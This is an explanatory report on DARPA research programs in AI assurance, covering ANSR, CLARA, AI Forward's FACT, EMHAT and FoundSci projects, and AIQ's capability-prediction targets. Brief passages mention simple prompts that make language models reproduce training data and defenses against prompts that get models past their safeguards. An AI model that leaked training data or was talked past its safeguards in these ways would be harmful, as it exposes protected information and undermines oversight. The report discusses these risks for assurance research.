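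Their other example is closer to ANSR's mission. A simulated drone flies along a wall in gusty weather. It must keep a minimum distance from the wall and the floor, and move closer whenever it is too far away. It estimates its position by satellite and by camera. The researchers assumed that the satellite estimate is accurate when reception is good and the camera estimate is accurate when the wind is light, and proved that the drone then behaves correctly. The proof covered 53 percent of the scenes. After eight hours of simulating the rest, the lower limit was 99.81 percent, compared with 99.61 percent for testing the drone as a whole, both with 99.9 percent confidence.

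The limit on the failure rate fell by about half, from 0.39 to 0.19 percent, roughly as expected, since the proof let the researchers cover about twice as many scenes in the same time. But small failure rates add up over repeated flights. If the true rate were 0.19 percent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent flights would be about 17 percent.

Both examples also leave out the hardest part of perception, which is interpreting images with a neural network. The car's "camera" takes the true distance from the simulator and adds a little random noise, and the drone's position sensors work similarly. The tests therefore don't include the strange mistakes that make networks difficult to assure. Vin and colleagues also leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. By contrast, Serbinowska and colleagues at Vanderbilt checked a real network completely, but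 in a world of only 100 squares.

Using AI to write proofs could make such arguments much less work to produce. In the ScenicProver work, the researchers spent a lot of time writing the car's proofs by hand, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. They don't have to trust the agent, because ScenicProver generates the statement to prove and Lean checks the proof, though not the assumptions about the sensors.

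Of the papers that use ANSR's own simulator, *NEUSIS*, published in a robotics journal in 2025, comes closest to the full mission. It is about searching within a time limit and offers no assurance case for the search.

No program-level results appear to be public, whether a score for a complete ANSR system against the remotely piloted baseline, a measure of how much performance it loses when the red team changes the scenario, or a report from the live exercise that DARPA planned as the final test. The individual papers can't substitute for these results because they use different tasks and baselines, and most of them don't measure assurance. Vanderbilt University writes on its ANSR project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, that the claimed advantages of neurosymbolic AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". Vanderbilt probably wrote this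 to justify the research, but nothing ANSR has published since clearly changes that assessment.

Under the original plan, ANSR should be almost over, since its phases add up to 48 months and would end in early January 2027 if the program started on schedule. The drop in its budget for 2026 also suggests that it is near its end, though Forecast International attributes part of the drop to a change in how DARPA groups its programs and only infers that ANSR was near completion. The program may be running late, since DARPA did not announce the teams until September 2023. DARPA does not seem to have announced that the program has ended or said whether the live exercise took place.

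### CLARA: reasoning inside the learning

DARPA has begun a smaller program, CLARA, on the same problem. It invited proposals on February 10, 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. DARPA (2026) later gave June 22 as the expected start. The Defense Sciences Office runs CLARA, while a different office runs ANSR. Each CLARA team can receive at most $2 million over two years, whereas SRI received $5.4 million from ANSR. The first phase lasts 15 months, so results are unlikely before late 2027.

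CLARA keeps ANSR's premise of combining machine learning with automated reasoning, and it also has independent evaluators check the results. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), the program manager's introductory slides, describes machine learning as widely applicable but weakly assured, and automated reasoning as the reverse. Unlike ANSR, CLARA has no drone or common mission. Teams choose their own problems, in areas such as supply chains, wargames or target selection, and evaluators also set joint exercises in which teams combine their software.

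Assurance also means something different in CLARA. ANSR's teams try to show that a system's behavior will meet a specification, while CLARA's software has to prove each answer it gives from rules and facts that people can inspect. An expert in the subject who knows no logic should be able to understand the proof, and each step may expand into no more than ten smaller ones. Grosof's evidence that this can work is a 2015 pilot on US banking regulations, which was about 1,000 times faster than a mostly manual process and raised about 100 times fewer false alarms. Banking regulations are a favorable case, though, because they are already written down.

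CLARA also differs in where the reasoning happens. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) distinguishes systems with reasoning "in the guts" of the learning from those in which a learned model only sends requests to a separate reasoner. NAVER, where a language model writes a rule for a logic program to run, looks more like the second kind. Grosof's example of closer integration is DeepProbLog, which trains a neural network and a set of probabilistic rules together. Given two handwritten digits and told only that they add up to eight, the system can work back through the rules of addition to adjust how the network reads each digit.

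Evidence from outside DARPA's programs suggests that this kind of integration helps with some tasks and not others. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary networks with versions in which a symbolic program replaced the final layers. The tasks included adding handwritten digits and identifying leaves from their shape, margin and texture. The hybrids were more robust where the task had a known logical operation, such as addition, and the input was large. Some hybrids reached the right answers through the wrong intermediate symbols, and these were easier to fool with altered inputs even though they were just as accurate on normal ones. Engineers can catch such a shortcut by inspecting the symbols, which is an advantage over an ordinary network, but they will miss it if they check only the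 accuracy.

CLARA's proofs are also subject to the perception problem. One of Grosof's examples is a rule against attacking a target that is too close to a school bus. The software could prove that it applied the rule to every bus it detected, but if it missed one, the decision would be disastrous even though the proof was correct. A questioner raised a related difficulty with DARPA, that probabilistic reasoning guarantees something only if the learned models' probabilities are accurate. DARPA answered that CLARA's systems should report how uncertain their probabilities are, for example as a range. That would help a commander, but the range also has to be accurate, and someone still has to decide how much risk to a school bus is acceptable.

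The program limits computation time to keep such proofs practical. With more expressive logic, people can state more of what they care about, but the computation can also take far longer. Grosof gives the example of 600 statements, each either true or false. A table with a probability for every combination would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than a 1 followed by 180 zeros. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 tables of 1,024 entries each are enough, for a total of 61,440 entries.

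CLARA therefore requires that computation time grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. If time grows with the cube of the input, doubling the input makes the computation take eight times as long, whereas with exponential growth a single extra statement can double the time. In the first phase the limit applies to producing answers, and in the second it also applies to training. Without the limit, a team could meet the requirement for proofs with a method that works only on toy problems. Grosof suggests staying within it partly by letting the software mark some questions "undefined" instead of working them out. The designers would then have to decide what the system does when a safety rule is marked undefined.

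A method with a polynomial limit can still be slow. The table that Serbinowska and colleagues used for their drone grows with the fourth power of the grid's width, so it becomes enormous on larger grids. The saving in Grosof's example depends on the groups being independent. If the same fog affects sensors in several groups, the software will still run quickly, but the probability it calculates will be wrong. When someone asked how teams should handle structure they don't know in advance, DARPA replied that learning it was one of the program's technical challenges, and disagreed that doing so would necessarily make the computation intractable again.

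## How AI Forward gathered and chose research ideas

The Information Innovation Office used AI Forward to decide what AI research to fund next, mainly by bringing outsiders together for two workshops. Unlike ANSR, which started from a hypothesis about what was wrong with neural networks and how to repair them, AI Forward had no technique to promote. It led directly to three short projects, and the office gave every DARPA program manager access to the rest of the material.

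DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'* reports that DARPA thought of AI Forward before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ExecutiveGov dates the program's introduction to that October. ChatGPT made the need for trustworthy AI more pressing. Turek told DefenseScoop that the new models were impressive but not reliable enough for life-or-death decisions, and that he was especially interested in research directions that commercial investment might not support. In Luckenbaugh's *DARPA Hosts Workshops To Develop 'Trustworthy AI'*, he gives the example of using a model to summarize a large body of intelligence reports. Models sometimes cite scientific papers that nobody wrote, and Turek said this would be fraud in intelligence analysis.

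DARPA (2023) named three areas of research, or thrusts, when it invited applications that February. Foundational theory was to establish what AI can do in principle and the limits of a particular system. AI engineering was to make systems work predictably outside the laboratory. Human-AI teaming was about systems that people of different backgrounds could work with easily and trust.

Turek explained the first two by comparing AI with bridges. An engineer designing a bridge knows what load it must carry and how far it must span. The engineer can divide the problem into smaller ones, use published standards to choose beams that will not bend too far, and know that the solutions will fit together. Turek told DefenseScoop that AI developers work more like someone who builds a bridge, drives cars and trucks over it, and, if it falls down, tries other designs until one stays up. They also learn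 what a large model can do only after building it.

Engineers who write contracts for each part of a drone are attempting the first way of working. But the comparison with bridges understates the difficulty, because a bridge engineer knows the heaviest load in advance, while people can ask a language model anything and nobody knows what the equivalent of that load would be.

### From 800 ideas to 35

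DARPA limited each workshop to about 100 people on the advice of KnowInnovation, which ran the workshops. Turek would not tell Luckenbaugh how many people had applied, but he expected to accept 25 to 30 percent, which would mean roughly 670 to 800 applications for the 200 places.

In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Fisher describes how participants were chosen. Applicants wrote about their background and the ideas they considered most important, and a panel of government AI experts looked for people who could come up with new ideas. The office also wanted a mix of disciplines and employers. It turned away people who asked only to observe, because earlier experience suggested that observers made participants less engaged.

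The participants began with prompts such as "Wouldn't it be great if" and stuck their answers on a wall. They put similar ideas together, then split into small groups to ask what each idea would take and what might make it impossible. Some people were assigned to find weaknesses. The groups kept returning to ideas that enough people wanted to work on, which reduced about 800 suggestions, many overlapping, to 35. Finally, they wrote three-page white papers and recorded ten-minute videos.

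Fisher lists the three most popular technical themes:

- human-AI alignment, meaning that a system does what people intend, including ways to describe intent formally;
- ways to characterize social norms, values and human qualities such as creativity;
- detection of, and defenses against, the "weaponization of values", a phrase Fisher does not explain.

Attacks that use AI were another popular theme. Fisher also mentions more specific proposals, including better evaluation of AI, systems that can reason about their own weaknesses, and AI that needs fewer resources and can run on small devices in the field.

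The office had planned to fund two AI Explorations but decided on three. DARPA had published the first call by November 2023, about three months after the second workshop. The pages for all three projects credit the workshops.

### FACT: slowing the conversation down

Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT) came from one of the proposals Fisher mentions. Companies want their chatbots to be pleasant and easy to use, but DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* warns that this ease can lead people to accept answers uncritically. FACT would add "friction", a remark or question that makes the user stop and think. The system might ask whether the user has explored other options, or list its own assumptions and ask whether they hold. To do this well, it has to track the user's assumptions and its own, estimate the consequences of a decision,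 and judge when an interruption is worth the delay.

Matthew Marge, who later ran AI Forge, managed the project. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers ask industry to use dialogue*, the project was to spend 18 months developing algorithms and then evaluating them in a military application such as mission planning or reconnaissance.

Colorado State University won one of the awards. Krishnaswamy (2024), in *DARPA FACT AIE Award*, argues that language models tend to accept even false premises because they cannot track and assess what the other person believes. Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, describe the group's attempt to train a model that does better. They used records of people solving problems together. In one set, 500 groups had to decide which cards would test a rule such as "a card with an even number on one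 side has a vowel on the other". Most people want to turn over the vowel, which cannot break the rule. Useful friction here would be to ask what the group would learn if the vowel card had an odd number on its other side.

People rarely interrupt each other in this way, only about three or four times per group in these records. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describe the disagreements in the dialogues, write possible interventions and score them. This gave them 68,618 training examples for the card puzzle, each with a better intervention w and a worse one l. If x is the dialogue so far and φ is a description of the disagreement, they calculate

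ΔR = log [π(w | φ, x) / π₀(w | φ, x)] − log [π(l | φ, x) / π₀(l | φ, x)],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an intervention and π₀ is the probability from the model it started as. If training doubles the probability of the better intervention and leaves the other unchanged, ΔR is log 2, or about 0.69. A second quantity, ΔR′, is the same except that the model sees only the dialogue and not the description of the disagreement. Training then minimizes

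(1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))²,

where β is a constant. The expression is zero when ΔR + ΔR′ equals 1/β, so the model learns to favor better interventions by a fixed margin and gains nothing from exceeding it.

Nath and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in this way and three others by standard methods. GPT-4o compared each version's interventions with those of a common reference model. On the card puzzle, it rated the new method's interventions better than the reference model's 75.7 percent of the time, against 70.8 percent for the best standard method. On simulated dialogues about weighing blocks, the figures were 91.5 and 83.0 percent. On transcripts of real people weighing blocks, they were 90.9 and 89.0 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

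GPT-4o both wrote the training examples and judged the results, so a model that had only learned GPT-4o's preferences would score well. The researchers also asked people to compare 100 of the generated pairs. Agreement on which intervention was better was nearly complete for the card puzzle and weaker for the blocks. But the researchers never tested the trained model with a group of people, so the experiment can't show whether its interruptions improve decisions. Nath and colleagues leave that to future work. They also warn that too much friction could halt a discussion, and suggest using a symbolic planner, an approach familiar to ANSR's teams, to allow interruptions only when the task is at risk.

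The same award helped pay for *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (2025) and *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025). FACT also supported *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at the University of Illinois. One of its tests, on physical tasks, measured success by the reduction in the number of actions the system took. The paper acknowledges that the field still needs ways to measure long-term benefits, which is a serious gap for a method that gives up speed now for a better decision later.

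The University of Maryland lists *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) among the papers of another FACT team, at the University of Southern California, the University of Maryland and Sydney. In its experiments, people checked factual claims using either a language model's explanations or ordinary search results. They were much faster with the explanations and about as accurate overall. But when the model was wrong, people trusted it too much and did worse than the baseline. The researchers then added a form of friction by showing arguments both for and against each claim. This reduced over-reliance, but people did no better than with the search results alone.

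That result supports FACT's account of the problem more than its proposed solution. If showing people the sources works as well as showing them opposing arguments from the model, then showing sources is preferable wherever they exist, because it is simpler. Friction may be more useful for decisions where nobody can look up the answer, such as how to plan a mission.

The team's other papers mostly use Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Gu and colleagues (2025) adapted Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing system, to advise people on moves and messages. In a dozen games, the advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes beat them. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2025) found that software was much better at detecting deceptive messages when it also received information about what the sender stood to gain. A warning based on that would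 be one way to add friction at the right time. No results from the military evaluation planned for FACT's second phase appear to be public.

### EMHAT: simulated teammates

Researchers have studied human teams for more than a century but know much less about teams that include AI. Experiments with real people are slow and expensive, and generative models change quickly, so Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT) set out to simulate the human teammates. According to DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, EMHAT researchers were to use generative AI to create "digital twins", simulations of various human teammates, and have them work with AI systems on tasks that resemble military ones. The two measures are how often teams complete the task compared with a baseline, and how well the AI adapts to its simulated partners' actions.

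DARPA's page does not list the teams. The clearest candidate is Aptima, a company in Massachusetts. Researchers at Aptima and Arizona State University wrote *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which has the same name as the project. To find out what a simulated person would have to reproduce, they analyzed conversations from an earlier DARPA program in which people worked with an AI adviser. They looked for patterns that predicted four kinds of trust, including trust in the AI's recommendations and trust that it had improved coordination. Some expressions of empathy went with greater trust, but empathetic replies in the form of suggestions seemed to lower both trust and coordination.

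Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that trust is hard to simulate. People may report that they trust a system and then not rely on it, or accept its advice because they are too busy to do otherwise. Language models also have difficulty with numerical rating scales, so Nguyen and colleagues consider having the simulated people answer on a scale of 1 to 10 and converting the answers. They suggest that digital twins may have the advantage of answering the same questionnaire repeatedly without getting tired, although this also makes them different from people.

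*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) presents VirT-Lab, a more complete tool built by the University of Notre Dame, Aptima and William & Mary. The work had DARPA funding and fits EMHAT closely, though it may belong to another program. A user describes a scenario, such as a rescue mission, in ordinary language and gives each team member a personality, a history and some knowledge. Language models then play the members, who move around a two-dimensional map, talk to one another and remember what happened. At the end, the software reports how the team and each member performed, and the user can interview the simulated members.

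Almutairi and colleagues compared a simulated rescue mission with one that real teams had carried out, and asked 12 people, some of them simulation professionals, to try the system. They conclude that it is realistic enough for studying teams. Twelve users can show whether a tool is easy to use and whether its output looks plausible, but plausibility is a weak test because language models are good at producing plausible text. The comparison with real teams is better evidence, though only for missions like that one.

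Distribution shift is a problem here too. Results from simulated missions apply to real soldiers only if the simulated soldiers make similar mistakes at similar rates, and checking this requires experiments with real soldiers. EMHAT's method is therefore more useful for finding possible failures, which researchers can then try to reproduce with people, than for ruling them out.

### FoundSci: an autonomous scientist

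Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery (FoundSci) had the most ambitious goal and has the least public documentation. DARPA's *FoundSci* starts from the premise that AI systems cannot generate novel hypotheses, mainly because people have to build in each field's background knowledge by hand, such as the electrochemical properties a valid protein must have. The project aimed to produce an AI agent that would find such knowledge on its own, propose hypotheses and experiments, and refine them. The agent was also supposed to estimate its own uncertainty and use that estimate to decide what to investigate next, so that human scientists could trust its conclusions.

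Velasquez, who also managed ANSR, ran the project. Defense One's *DARPA seeks AI-powered 'autonomous scientist' to help researchers* (2023) reports that DARPA offered up to $1 million and wanted a system that could handle problems at least ten times as large and work at least ten times as fast. Velasquez compared the system to tools that already wrote code for programmers, and suggested protein folding as a test case.

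No team or paper that credits FoundSci appears to be public. Meanwhile, work elsewhere has gone beyond its premise. *Kosmos* (2025) describes Edison Scientific's AI scientist, which works on a dataset for up to 12 hours, alternating between analysis, reading and new hypotheses. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Of the discoveries in the paper, three matched findings from manuscripts that the system had not accessed during its run, and four were new to the scientific literature. In April 2026 DARPA (2026) invited proposals on the mathematics needed to speed up and understand discovery by autonomous agents, but the call came from the Defense Sciences Office and has no stated connection with FoundSci.

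### What the workshops changed

Turek had hoped to find research that companies would not do on their own. FACT fit that aim best of the three, because a company that sells a chatbot has little reason to make it interrupt customers. EMHAT is a less clear case. FoundSci fit the aim least, because a company built the kind of system it described within about two years of the call.

The chosen projects also matched the workshops' most popular themes only loosely. FACT relates to alignment, because it tries to make a user's assumptions and intentions explicit. But none of the three set out to define intent formally, characterize social norms, or defend against the weaponization of values or AI-enabled attacks. DARPA does not seem to have explained how it narrowed 35 ideas to three. It may never have intended to choose by popularity, since it generally leaves such choices to its managers. Projects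 of 18 months may also have suited ideas that a team could prototype quickly, unlike a formal theory of human intent.

The same bias may explain what happened to the three thrusts. FACT and EMHAT both belong to human-AI teaming, and FoundSci applies AI to science. None of these efforts addressed the problem Turek described with his bridge comparison, that engineers lack a theory for predicting whether an AI system will work.

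The workshops may have influenced DARPA's work beyond the three projects. Fisher expected program managers to use the material when developing new programs. In *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2023), a general call for proposals issued that October, DARPA promised to use AI Forward to explore new directions. Its successor, *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025), still linked to the AI Forward page. But managers do not have to record where their ideas come from, so outsiders can't measure this influence. When DARPA set priorities for AI Forge in 2026, it asked a different group, made up of frontier AI companies and, by its count, more than fifteen government chief AI officers.

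AIQ looks like a product of the workshops, though no public document appears to connect the two. It seeks the kind of theory that the first thrust called for, better evaluation was among the proposals Fisher mentioned, and DARPA announced it seven months after publishing the interview with her. DARPA's page on AI Forward does not mention AIQ. Neither does the interview, but it came too early for the omission to mean much. AIQ's program manager could have drawn on the white papers or reached the same idea independently, since the lack of a theory was a common complaint well before the workshops.

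## What AIQ asks researchers to predict and how it scores them

With AIQ, DARPA is trying to develop the theory that Turek said AI engineers lack. The agency hypothesizes that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modeling, can guarantee what a generative model is able to do. It also wants to know when a capability will or won't appear, and why.

In DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), Patrick Shafto, the program's manager, complained that a model's quiz answers may change when the questions are reworded. Quizzes work fairly well for people because their abilities tend to go together. A student who can multiply 17 by 24 can almost certainly multiply 24 by 17, so a teacher doesn't need to ask both. The same can't be assumed of language models, and DARPA warned that changing only the order of the words in a question can produce a completely different answer.

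Two models could each solve 62 out of 100 arithmetic problems, one because it learned to do arithmetic of moderate difficulty and the other because it saw many of the problems in training and memorized the answers. If someone rewords the problems, the first model might still solve about 62 and the second only 30. AIQ's researchers have to find a way to predict the new scores before anyone runs the new test.

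Researchers also have to predict what a model can't do. DARPA's example is a 2023 study by Nasr and colleagues, who found simple prompts that made language models reproduce their training data, sometimes thousands of characters at a time. DARPA says this weakness gets worse as models grow. An intelligence agency that trained a model on secret documents would want a guarantee that no prompt could extract them, which a high test score can't provide.

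### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the solicitation, DARPA also took a side in a dispute over "emergent abilities", which small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. If abilities appear without warning, tests of today's models can't show what a larger one will do, and AIQ can't achieve part of its goal. DARPA wrote that researchers had shown the sudden jumps to be a consequence of "improper scoring metrics", citing *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023).

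Their argument is easiest to see with addition. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If accuracy on single digits rises steadily as models get larger, accuracy on whole answers will stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climb steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit, and the improvement became much smoother. They also tested small models on more questions and found that some scores that had appeared to be zero were low but above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the reported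 emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

DARPA treated the question as more settled than it was. Schaeffer and colleagues had criticized only the emergent abilities reported so far, and said that large models might still have some. Du and colleagues then found, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), that on some tasks models do no better than chance until their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, falls below a threshold. The effect remained when they used smoother metrics. Also in 2024, Schaeffer and another group of colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the particular wrong options as well as the right one, and those probabilities are hard to predict as models grow. By 2026 the organizers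 of a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), several of whom take part in AIQ, were again calling the matter a debate. ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026) gives it as an example of how little anyone can predict about these models.

A smoother metric doesn't solve the practical problem either, because someone who needs a sum needs all ten digits to be right. A theory could predict the accuracy on single digits and convert it to accuracy on whole answers, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the theory predicts 95 percent per digit and the true figure is 94, it is wrong by about 1 percent. For whole answers, it then predicts 60 percent when the true figure is 54, which is wrong by 11 percent and would miss AIQ's target.

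### Three levels of prediction

AIQ has three capability levels, which differ in how much a prediction has to cover. At the level of specific problems, researchers predict how a model will do on questions close to ones it has already answered. For example, a model may have correctly worked out the average speed of a train that covers 60 miles in an hour and a half. A theory might then have to predict whether the model will still be right if the question mentions a bus instead of a train, or gives the time before the distance.

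DARPA suggests scoring such predictions by leave-k-out cross-validation. Evaluators might take a set of 500 questions, hide the model's results on 50 of them, and ask a team to predict those results from the other 450. They would then repeat this with a different 50 hidden.

This procedure can be much easier than the problem Shafto described. If evaluators choose the hidden questions at random, those questions will resemble the visible ones, and a team with no theory could do well by predicting that the average will stay the same. Evaluators would really test a theory if they hid all the reworded questions, or every question of one type. DARPA requires comparisons with existing methods, which should show whether a theory does better than simple averaging.

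The next level concerns classes of problems, such as logical reasoning, that contain far more questions than anyone could ask. DARPA divides these classes by language ability, type of problem and subject. Researchers also have to work out what happens when a task draws on several abilities. Suppose a nurse asks a model, in French, to convert a dose of medicine from one unit to another. If the model understands French questions, converts units correctly and knows the medicine 90 percent of the time each, and these abilities are independent, it will succeed about 73 percent of the time. But it may convert units well only in English. A useful theory would have to predict that kind of interaction, which separate scores for the three abilities wouldn't show.

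At the last level, which DARPA calls "natural classes", researchers instead start with a class of problems and predict which model will handle it best. DARPA asks, for example, whether Llama or Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning. It wants researchers to work this out from the architecture, the basic design of the network, rather than by testing both models. Some of the methods DARPA mentions would let them do so before training, when a developer could still choose a different design.

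One correct choice between two models would prove little, because a guess is right half the time. Ten in a row would be more convincing, since the chance of guessing them all is 1 in 1,024. Even then, architecture might not explain the result, because Llama and Phi-2 are both transformers, the standard design for language models, and they differ in size and training data. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to compare models that differ in little else.

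### Theory teams and testing teams

DARPA expected mathematicians, statisticians and theoretical computer scientists to lead the theory teams. Each team chooses at least one of the three levels, derives results about generalization, and writes software that demonstrates the results on its own data. Teams can draw on many kinds of mathematics, including geometry and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. They must identify the main assumptions behind their predictions.

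The testing teams consist of computational, cognitive and behavioral scientists. They run the theorists' software on larger models and datasets, and a government team helps them design the tests. No organization can be both theorist and tester, so a theory has to work when people who did not develop it test it. DARPA also strongly encourages performers to release their software under open licenses, which would let outsiders repeat the tests.

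The first 18-month phase covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and the choice of architecture. Each phase ends with an evaluation. An amendment moved the application deadlines by up to a week but kept the levels and phases, according to GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*.

In 2024 DARPA planned to evaluate the theories on Llama, Meta's family of language models, and one of five others:

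- Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft;
- ViT, an image network from Google;
- LLaVA, which answers questions about images;
- Kosmos-2, a Microsoft model that handles both images and text;
- Stable Diffusion, which makes images from descriptions.

The list covers different kinds of input, developers and designs, so a theory that worked only for one company's language models should do badly. ViT is an odd choice for a program about generative models, since people mostly use it to classify images. All six models were well behind the best ones by late 2026. The testers may have moved on to newer models, since Kitware now describes its work as evaluating guarantees about frontier models.

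Anyone can download these models and examine the numbers inside them. But DARPA's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024), describes the goal as assessing capabilities "without access to internals". Researchers call this black-box access, and it is usually all that customers of a proprietary model get. DARPA reasoned that open models would speed up the research because their architectures resemble those of proprietary ones. For the evaluation, it planned to "close" them by training them further, presumably so that teams could not rely on what they had learned from the published versions.

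### What the 5 percent target requires

At the level of specific problems, DARPA wants predictions within 5 percent of the test value. If the 5 percent is relative and a model's test accuracy on some kind of question is 62 percent, a prediction can be off by up to 3.1 percentage points (0.05 × 62). Any prediction from 58.9 to 65.1 percent is then close enough.

Evaluators could get this close without a theory by asking enough questions. With n independent questions and a margin of error t, the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is

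P( |measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t ) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side has to be 0.05. Solving for n gives

n = ln(40) / 2t²,

and with t at 0.031 the answer is about 1,920 questions. The inequality is cautious because it holds whatever the true accuracy is. A common approximation that makes use of the 62 percent figure gives about 940.

A small test would also be a poor way to score a theory. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 62 percent will often score 57 or 67 percent by chance, so a team that correctly predicted 62 percent would miss the target about half the time. Evaluators need many questions for each prediction to reduce the effect of chance on the score.

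Even a test of 1,920 questions doesn't measure a model's accuracy on other kinds of questions. Suppose half the questions are simple sums, which the model gets right 94 percent of the time, and half are word problems, which it gets right 30 percent of the time. Its average is 62 percent. If the model is then used in an office where four questions in five are word problems, its accuracy will be about 43 percent. This change in the mix of questions is an example of distribution shift. If the office also asks about contracts, which the test did not cover, the inequality gives no information about those answers.

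Adding reworded questions doesn't necessarily help. Evaluators could produce some 1,900 questions by writing about 19 versions of each of 100 problems. But if the model tends to get all versions of a problem right or all of them wrong, they learn little more than they would from 100 independent questions, for which the same inequality gives a margin of nearly 14 points. If the model's answers do vary with the wording, the extra versions are informative, but only about the kinds of rewording the evaluators thought of.

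AIQ therefore needs a result that connects the questions evaluators have asked with those they haven't. Researchers might prove, for example, that if two sets of questions are close enough by some measure, accuracy can differ between them by at most a certain amount. They would then have to show that the new questions are that close to the ones already asked.

The target is also a weak standard for high-stakes work. If a theory predicts that a model will be right 99 percent of the time and the true figure is 95 percent, the prediction is within 5 percent, but the model makes five times as many mistakes as predicted. Someone who relies on the model to identify vehicles or calculate doses needs to know how many mistakes it will make. A target of 5 percent of the error rate would be much stricter. For a model that is 95 percent accurate, the prediction would have to be within a quarter of a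 percentage point. By the cautious formula, estimating accuracy that closely by testing alone would take about 295,000 questions.

The relative target is demanding when accuracy is low. If a model is right only 10 percent of the time, a prediction can be off by at most half a percentage point, a difference evaluators may care very little about.

### MAGNET and its evaluation cards

Kitware, one of AIQ's testers, is building the Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit. Its workshop paper, *MAGNET*, explains that AIQ evaluates claims about models, unlike an ordinary benchmark, which evaluates a model itself. The testers check whether a theoretical guarantee holds in practice when its assumptions are met.

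Each claim goes on an evaluation card. Kitware describes the card as a "contract" between developers and evaluators that records the claim, its constraints and anything else needed to test it. MAGNET then runs the experiment in a form that others can repeat.

The claim on a card might be, for example, that rewording a question changes Llama's accuracy by no more than three points, provided the new wording is sufficiently similar to the old one. The card would have to define "sufficiently similar" and specify the version of Llama, the questions and the number of trials. Writing this down in advance prevents a theorist from deciding, after a bad result, that the new wordings were too different to count.

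If the wordings meet the definition and accuracy still falls by ten points, either the proof has an error, the software doesn't match the theorem, or the theorem depends on an assumption that the card left out. If the wordings don't meet the definition, the theorem doesn't apply, so the result isn't evidence against it. But a theorem that rarely applies to real questions is not much use, so testers should also report how often its assumptions hold.

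Claims that involve probability take more work to test, because one failure doesn't refute a guarantee that should hold 95 percent of the time. If a guarantee fails exactly 5 percent of the time, 20 independent tests will produce three or more failures about 8 percent of the time, but five or more only about 0.3 percent of the time. Five or more failures would therefore be good reason to doubt the guarantee.

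The paper on *MAGNET* describes experiments that "verify or falsify" claims, but they are better at falsifying them. A claim about every rewording can pass thousands of tests and still be false. A claim can also pass because it is too vague, since no result could refute a prediction that accuracy will be between 0 and 100 percent. AIQ's 5 percent target guards against this by requiring theorists to predict a narrow range.

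Kitware also plans to produce difficult questions outside the domains that existing tests cover, using generative and adversarial methods. These would test generalization better than questions withheld at random. The toolkit is supposed to work with text, images or both. Kitware still called it a prototype in the workshop paper it presented in December 2025.

Work on the theorems is also becoming more automated. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports that Shafto's July talk covered using AI to translate theories into Lean. Someone still has to check that the translation matches what the mathematician meant.

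### Awards and progress

DARPA has publicly named only some of AIQ's performers, though Kitware says there are many teams. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) dates Kitware's award to May 19, 2025. SAM Daily shows that DARPA awarded $1,768,725 four days earlier to SRI International, which also works on ANSR. SRI's award notice does not specify whether it is developing theories or testing them.

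Researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University probably also received an AIQ award. University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* doesn't name the program, but the project closely resembles AIQ. The team wants language models to give consistent answers when people phrase a question slightly differently, and is studying how size, architecture and training affect performance on unfamiliar tasks. It is also working on defenses against prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. These defenses go beyond AIQ's solicitation, which concentrates on predicting what models do and doesn't call for making them safer.

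The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for measurement standards, is a partner in AIQ. DARPA said it would work closely with NIST and the Defense Department so that people could be confident in predictions of how deployed systems will perform, but it has not described NIST's role in more detail. A natural task for NIST would be to turn successful methods into standards that other agencies can use. AIQ's government team is already supposed to help document good practice in evaluation.

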